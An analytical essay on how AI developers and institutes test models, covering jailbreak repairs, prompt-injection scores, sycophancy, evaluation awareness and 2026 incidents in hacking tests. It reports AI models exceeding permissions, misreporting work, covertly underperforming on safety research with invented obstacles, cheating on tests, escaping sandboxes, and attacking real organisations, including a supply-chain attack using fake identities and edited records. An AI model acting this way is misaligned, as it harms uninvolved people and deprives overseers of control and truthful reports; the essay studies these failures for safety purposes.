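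The fix also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't published how many, but if programmers sent ten million harmless requests a day and the new classifier wrongly blocked one more in every thousand, 10,000 more would go to the weaker model each day. This is hard to avoid with Amazon's technique because the attack looks like routine programming. Blocking an odd string of symbols affects almost no ordinary users, but a classifier that tries to catch attacks among requests to repair code will often block harmless ones.

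OpenAI made a similar tradeoff. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but also cause some friction for harmless users.

The 99% covers only the reported technique. Someone who changes the wording, splits up the task or invents a different pretext may succeed more often, and Anthropic gave no figure for such variants. To measure this properly, a developer has to train on some attacks and test on others left out of the training data.

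In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues assumed that developers would never stop every jailbreak in advance and asked how quickly they could react to a new one. They used a language model to generate many variations on a few observed attacks, then trained a classifier on the variations. The classifier worked very well against further attacks of the same kinds. It also helped, though less, against variants it had not been trained on. This gives some support to the optimists' claim that a repair can cover more than a single case, but the variants still came from recognisable families of attack, and the attackers did not adapt to the new classifier.

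OpenAI's more recent results on prompt injection show how different the scores for familiar and stronger attacks can be. OpenAI tested its models on known attacks hidden in data from connectors, which link a model to services such as email. It also tested improved versions of these attacks in search results and the output of other tools. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Model | Known attacks through connectors | Stronger attacks through search and other tools |
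|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GPT-5.4 had nearly solved the known set but scored about 30 points lower on the stronger one. Anyone who saw only the known-set scores would have concluded two models too early that the work was almost finished. Both scores rose with every later model in the table, so the improvement seems to reach beyond the easiest attacks. However, the two sets use different tools, and OpenAI may have trained later models on attacks like the stronger ones, so this isn't a clean test of generalisation.

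In August, OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer trained through repeated contests with a defending model. GPT-Red looks for new strategies as it trains, so memorising old attacks should help a model less against it than against a fixed list. OpenAI says GPT-Red is currently best at prompt injections that use human-like strategies. Other automated attackers are improving too. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers can use such tools to check their repairs, but attackers who build their own can use them to get around those repairs.

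The institute's work on Sol is the most direct recent evidence, because the attackers saw each repair and tried again. They succeeded in every round, so none of OpenAI's repairs between rounds blocked every attack the team thought of next, though they may have blocked many. OpenAI says the jailbreaks often took hours to develop, but doesn't say whether later ones took longer. If they did, that would suggest the repairs were removing whole families of attack. Publishing the hours spent in each round would show whether the time increased, without revealing anything about the attacks.

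Developers can also loosen a safeguard after it has been tested. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, which frustrated people asking ordinary questions about health. On August 7, Anthropic replaced it with a more precise classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. But FAR.AI had published its result of zero for Fable 5 nine days earlier, while the original classifier was still in use. That result may have come partly from blocking nearly all biology questions, and someone would have to repeat the search to learn whether it holds for the narrower classifier.

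## Harmful behaviour that tests caught or missed before release

An AI model can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. It may encourage someone to make a reckless decision, claim to have checked facts it never looked up, or use a password without permission. Developers look for such faults with fixed sets of questions, simulated workplaces, trial sessions with staff, and tests on a small share of users.

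Before a release, testers may look for a fault and find it, or look for it and miss it. They may notice something odd and decide that it doesn't matter. Or nobody may look for the fault at all. OpenAI's recent models provide examples of all four outcomes:

| Outcome | Case | Result of the tests | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought and found | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its permissions and misreporting its work | below OpenAI's standard | OpenAI cancelled the release |
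| Sought and found | GPT-5.6 Sol overreaching in coding tasks | a serious case in about 1 in 400 tasks | OpenAI released the model and published the rate |
| Sought and missed | GPT-5.4 pretending to search the web | forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers | 35.2 per 100,000 in real use |
| Sought and missed | GPT-6 Astra doing worse work on safety research | AISI found no sabotage | OpenAI's researchers noticed the weaker work |
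| Noticed but discounted | GPT-4o flattering its users | some testers felt that something was off | OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days |
| Never sought | GPT-5.1 pretending to search the web | no test for it | the behaviour appeared in real use |

These cases are not a representative sample, so counting the rows wouldn't show how often testing works. They all come from one developer, and they favour faults that became public. A fault that a developer finds and removes during training harms no users and usually attracts no attention.

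In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six misbehaviours from the previous six months of training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to cite a web page for a list of large lakes. It couldn't provide a citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. Another model needed earnings figures, tried to get them with an access key it had found in a public repository, and made them up when that failed. OpenAI said these were individual incidents and not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, as Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. It also said it publishes such cases less often than it would like.

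### The update that flattered people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively agreeable, a problem researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update came to be released. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognised a problem. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

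The update's scores on fixed sets of questions generally looked good in OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Employees who specialise in how the models should behave had also spent time talking to it. Some said it felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked deception and made-up facts, but mainly to monitor general progress. The automated tests and user trials gave good results, while a few testers had vague doubts. OpenAI went ahead with the release, and later called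 this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the testers' judgement.

The user trial measured whether people liked the model's answers, which favoured a sycophantic model because sycophantic answers please people. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but no less misleading. The training had a similar weakness, because one of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

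Whether OpenAI should have listened to its testers at the time depends on how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had thought every one of them felt off, their doubts would have been little use as a warning. The company's account doesn't include how often testers had raised such doubts before.

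OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early. These changes should help catch the next sycophantic model. Letting testers' doubts block a release may be more valuable, because testers can notice a problem before anyone has named it or written a test for it.

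### Conversations that go on for hours

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Even if safeguards never weakened, a longer conversation would give them more chances to fail. If each answer had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 answers would have an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. Tests with only a handful of exchanges would therefore underestimate the risk in long conversations, and by even more if the risk per answer also rises as the conversation goes on.

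Long conversations are hard to test because each answer affects what the user says next. A common shortcut is to give the model a prewritten conversation and grade only its final answer. This can show how the model responds to a user who is already in distress, but not whether its own earlier answers would have made the distress worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model says and OpenAI grades every answer. The conversations cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three. OpenAI chose situations that its models had handled badly, so the scores don't show how often real users get harmful answers. Each score is the share of answers that were safe, so a conversation with 99 good answers and one disastrous one would still score 99%.

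It is hard to say whether OpenAI missed the 2025 problem in testing or never tested for it. The answer depends on whether it was already testing conversations long enough for the safeguards to weaken.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or relied on outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also more likely than its predecessor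 to misreport what it had done.

The improvement and the faults may be connected. An agent that doesn't give up easily is more useful, but it may also look for a way around an obstacle that somebody put there for a reason.

The tests caught the problems before release, and the decision fits OpenAI's promise after the sycophancy episode to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. But the press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell below the standard, or by how much the earlier GPT-6 Astra exceeded it. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, says the company expected to train the model's base further to make new GPT-6 models, and to study what had caused the problems.

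In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have considered it acceptable with stronger monitoring. Outsiders would need rates for both models on the same test to tell an improvement from a lower standard for release.

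OpenAI had also released a model with a known fault that summer. Before GPT-5.6 Sol became public, the company estimated how often the model would do something in employees' coding tasks that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the rate as 0.251%, or about one task in 400. At that rate, someone who gave the model ten such tasks a day could expect a serious incident about every 40 days.

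METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had trouble measuring the same model's ability because it broke the rules of coding tests so often. METR estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider either number a reliable measure of the model's ability.

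### Giving old conversations to a new model

OpenAI got its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by having the new model continue tasks that employees had already given to earlier ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how this works for ordinary ChatGPT conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
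2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Use an automated audit to search these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Choose a fixed way of grading each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of bad answers as a forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

Most safety tests use prompts that testers chose for their difficulty, so the results can't show how common failures will be after release. Testing on random conversations finds failures less efficiently but gives a much better estimate of how common they will be.

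Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

Replaying conversations was much better than using OpenAI's difficult prompts at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across several releases, there were 13 cases in which both methods gave a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in seven, about what chance would give. With so few cases, luck may explain part of the gap. Still, this is direct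 evidence that a model's performance on prompts chosen to make it fail can be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. They correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but many kinds of misbehaviour were about as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, so assuming that nothing would change would also have worked well. The replay method was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the nine whose rate changed less. This is encouraging because developers most need a forecast when rates change, but nobody knows before the release which rates those will be.

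### The fault that nobody had on the list

In the conversations they studied, Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new misbehaviour, which they call calculator hacking. The model used its web browser to do a calculation but behaved as if it had searched for information. The behaviour began with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI wasn't tracking it at the time.

The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have caught calculator hacking before release. This matters because most tests can find only what somebody thought to look for. But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. They describe the result as limited evidence that the audit can find new faults.

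When the researchers did look for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If they had reproduced the environment perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. That suggests engineers can fix much of the problem, but a developer who had relied on the forecast would have been falsely reassured.

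The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had predicted that no new kind would appear in more than about 0.003% of answers. If 500 million people each received ten answers a week, a behaviour just below that rate could still occur about 150,000 times a week. The researchers also point out that simulating a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

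The method also depends on new conversations resembling old ones. If a release adds a feature, people will use it in ways that don't appear in earlier conversations. The study left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Because the new model writes only one answer in each conversation, the simulation can't show how a user and the model might lead each other astray over several hours. Simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those forecasts were for overall rates, not for the rare conversations that go badly wrong.

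Researchers outside OpenAI can use a weaker version of the method without the company's permission. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. They were better than guessing at predicting which of two models would misbehave more, and were right 63.9% of the time.

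### Simulating an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to replay because the files and services it acts on may have changed since. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model make up plausible results for the agent's actions.

To check whether these simulations were realistic, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator more information, including the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of similar actions. The judge then picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

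Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave 54,218 past employee tasks to both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged seriously objectionable behaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one case, someone asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, with no sign that anyone had allowed this. In another, Astra changed a safeguard so that it could deploy code that nobody had reviewed.

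Sol's 73 flags amount to 0.135% of tasks, about half the 0.251% that OpenAI reported for Sol in the summer. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the measured rate depends on the tasks, the simulator and the monitor. Comparing two models on identical tasks is more reliable, but OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so the comparison mainly helps predict risks inside the company.

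### Whether the model knows it is in a test

Even a representative set of tasks may mislead developers if the model recognises a test. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness in several ways:

- They show a model a complete transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. This measures how well the model can tell them apart when asked.
- They search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that someone is testing its alignment. This measures what the model volunteers.
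- They search the chain of thought for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2. In their results, "scheming" means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else, which is the definition in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). "Reward hacking" means getting a good score without doing the task properly.

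| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 identified nearly every conventional test when asked, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Without being asked, it mentioned an alignment test much less often, and in only 1.2% of the tests for reward hacking. A developer who counts only unprompted mentions may therefore greatly underestimate how well a model can recognise tests. Replayed conversations were about as hard to identify as real ones, which is probably the biggest advantage of replaying conversations over conventional tests.

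The model also mistook about one real conversation in 20 for a test, often because a user was trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. These mistakes could be dangerous if a model were less careful when it thought it was being tested.

Newer models make the problem harder, though the trend isn't a steady rise. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. Astra's rate was 50.6% at maximum effort. Forkast, a news site, reports that the rate in Apollo's earlier tests was 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 but 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two GPT-5.5 figures differ too much for rates from separate rounds of testing to be treated as one series. OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according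 to the summary that thezvi quotes.

In the simulated employee tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often than Sol's, 9.6% of the time compared with 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%. Because several different models had produced those original sessions, OpenAI puts more weight on a realism check, in which a judge picked Astra's simulated sessions over the real ones 42.6% of the time. That is reasonable, but the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may detect flaws in a simulation that Sol misses.

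### Recognising a test and acting on it

When a model recognises a test, the danger is that it behaves better because it is being watched, though recognising the test need not change its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

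The effect on a measured failure rate could be small or very large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks that it believes are real and never in those it suspects are tests. If it suspects half the tests, the measured rate will be 0.5%, an error that a cautious developer can allow for. If it suspects 99% of them, the measured rate will be 0.01%, and the developer will think the model is 100 times as safe as it is. The share of samples in which Astra mentioned being evaluated is close to the first case. But if newer models can identify conventional tests as easily as GPT-5.2 did, and act on this without mentioning it, the second case is possible.

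OpenAI separately tries to measure "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the point of the test. An automated monitor reads the model's chain of thought and judges whether the behaviour followed from the reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour. The model might have behaved the same way without it, or hidden its reasons.

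OpenAI also compared the models after excluding every employee task in which either had mentioned being evaluated. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Openly stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain why Astra seemed better behaved, but unstated awareness still might, especially since OpenAI found in its tests that Astra was less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought.

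In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often mentioned being evaluated and the testing lasted only three days.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task, or took similar malicious steps, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra often considered that everything might be simulated, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If it attacked only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results are less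 worrying. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before attacking them.

OpenAI had run a similar test, in which it gave the models almost impossible hacking problems and planted an easier target that they weren't supposed to attack. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result was a poor predictor of its behaviour in AISI's test, even though both tests involved hard hacking problems and a tempting shortcut.

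Testers can learn about a model's behaviour without knowing what it believes by giving it matched tasks that differ in only one respect. OpenAI did this after its researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety and alignment research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the company's account. Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI's monitors didn't flag this as misalignment, and the chain of thought usually contained no obvious decision to underperform. AISI had looked for sabotage of safety research before the release and found none.

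OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities work. The comparison showed a pattern that a tester might have missed by reading a single session, where the poor work could look like an honest mistake. Even a suspicion that all the tasks were tests wouldn't alone explain why Astra did worse on one kind.

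The comparison doesn't show Astra's motive, and AISI may have been right to conclude from its tests that the model wasn't deliberately sabotaging the research. Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks a simpler explanation is that the model found the safety tasks "sketchy" but didn't want to refuse openly. When the researchers added instructions to be careful, the gap grew by 50%.

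## Tests that caused harm themselves

Provoked failures can replace accidents only if the tests are cheap and harmless. Tests of chatbots mostly are, but in 2026, agents attacked uninvolved people and organisations during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

All of these tests measured how well models could hack. They used a capture-the-flag format, in which the tester hides secret data (the flag) in a simulated network and the model has to break in and find it. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards in the public versions of the models to find out the most the models could do.

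| Test | Who was harmed | Who noticed | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test, July | Hugging Face and a few account holders elsewhere | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's models in an environment run by Irregular, from April | three organisations, and others that ran a malicious package | Anthropic, in a review of old records | three to four months for the earliest |
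| OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment | the owner of a website | Irregular | 6 days after Irregular told OpenAI |
| AISI's test, July 25 to 28 | nobody, as far as AISI could find | AISI's security team | 7 days after the alert |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had no direct internet access, only a service that fetched software packages for them. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. When they got stuck, they looked for answers on other companies' systems. On July 11 and 12, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount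 of private data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most agents had already obtained the flag by cheating. But some had read the test's published code and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the flag, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the extra attacks did not improve their scores.

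In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who led the response to an outage in early July didn't know what this activity meant. OpenAI rebuilt the package service and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

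OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be too favourable, since the company improved the system after the break-in to recognise this kind of behaviour. In July, the monitors weren't running on these tests. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

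OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that it covered only July 7 to 13. The analysis therefore excluded the missed warnings of May and June, which matter most for judging how OpenAI runs its tests.

### Break-ins from Irregular's test environment

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, had provided the test environment. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

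In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

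Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, which helps explain why nobody noticed for months. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the activity either.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation. That is fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 also reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it wasn't.

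On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar accident. One of its models had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target in Irregular's environment, and had used credentials it found to operate the site. This resembles Anthropic's first incident so closely that models from both companies may have attacked the same website, though neither company named it. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in that environment.

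### Nineteen actions at the UK institute

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. It deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. The model created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment.

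The 10 runs included nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with Sol (3%). These are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also given some agents faulty instructions, which made them think they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But other agents had what they needed to solve it properly and still misbehaved.

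General network monitoring raised the alert on July 28, three days after the activity began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test. It concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful.

It is unclear how far the agent understood that the people were real. In The Jerusalem Post's *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI argues that Mythos apparently knew, and that Anthropic therefore has less control over its models than it thinks. AISI's own analysis found mixed evidence, but the harm to the maintainer would have been the same either way.

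### A failure that nobody was trying to provoke

These tests were meant to show whether the models could hack. They also showed that the models would attack strangers to finish a task, which none of the testers had set out to learn. Nobody provoked these failures on purpose, so counting them as successes for red-teaming would be misleading. They were accidents that affected Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

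The testers did find the behaviour earlier than they would have without any hacking tests. But a score for hacking ability doesn't measure restraint, and a run that ended in a break-in at a real company could look like an ordinary attempt at the task. Anthropic had the evidence in its records for months, but found the break-ins only when OpenAI's incident gave it a reason to look.

AISI had a better chance to foresee the problem, because it had studied a milder form of it. On July 21, four days before its own incident began, it published results on cheating in its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, none of which had instructions to cheat:

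| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Cheating included searching for solutions online and attacking systems that weren't part of the test. During a task that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure. The cheating rates are lower bounds, since the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

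AISI worried that cheating would make the models look more capable than they were, and that a more capable model could do more damage with the same rate of cheating. Yet it began the July test with open internet access and no specific instructions on how to use it. The institute admits that it had accepted this risk for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough. Testers had already seen nearly all the factors that led to the accident, but hadn't tested them together.

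The cheating study also makes OpenAI's reliance on monitoring a little less reassuring. In 40% of the cases where Sol cheated, its written reasoning contained no sign of unauthorised action. When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. A monitor that reads actions as well as reasoning can catch some of these cases, but asking the model afterwards is a poor substitute for monitoring.

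### Provoking the attack without a target

Once AISI knew that an agent might attempt a supply-chain attack, it could try to provoke one. In its September study, AISI gave OpenAI's models a hacking task in an environment where they could also attack software outside the task. It switched off the models' cyber classifiers but simulated all of the agents' tool use. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the agents had no access to any real network, computer or code repository.

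In the simulation described in Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, GPT-6 Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts and then proposed an attack that nobody had asked for. It chose a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to support the change. Then it submitted the code to a simulated reviewer who could approve it.

Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, though AISI tested it fewer times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

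AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The attacks became much less common, but Astra still occasionally completed one. A clear statement of limits is worth including in every hacking test because it takes almost no effort, but it can't be the only protection.

Stating the limits also changes what the test measures. Ordinary users won't list everything an agent mustn't do, so developers need to know how it behaves when nobody has thought to forbid something. Testing this means leaving the limits vague, which is much safer when there is no real target.

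The study supports the optimists in one important way. AISI reproduced a failure many times, compared three models and tested a partial remedy without exposing any maintainer to malicious code. AISI could not have done this by studying the July incident alone. Developers can also act on such results, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its authority.

The 29.2% figure is a less certain guide to behaviour outside the simulation. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, and it could have raised or lowered the rate. The rate of completed attacks also depends on how easily the simulated reviewer can be fooled, whereas the real maintainer refused in July.

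The two tests allow only a weak comparison. None of Sol's 35 runs in July completed a supply-chain attack. If its true rate had been 6.3%, there would have been about a 10% chance of seeing none, so the results don't clearly conflict. Testing Mythos 5 in the simulation would be more useful, because that model made the most serious attempt in July, but the published rates cover only OpenAI's models.

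AISI built this test around a failure that had already happened. It says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open problem. Testers can use simulation to reproduce a known failure without causing harm, but to find a new one they still have to imagine it or let agents explore a simulation widely enough to run into it.

### What safer testing costs

The first harm to the developers was lost time. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records a temporary halt in training. Irregular paused the tests in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet. AISI stopped the related runs and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models.

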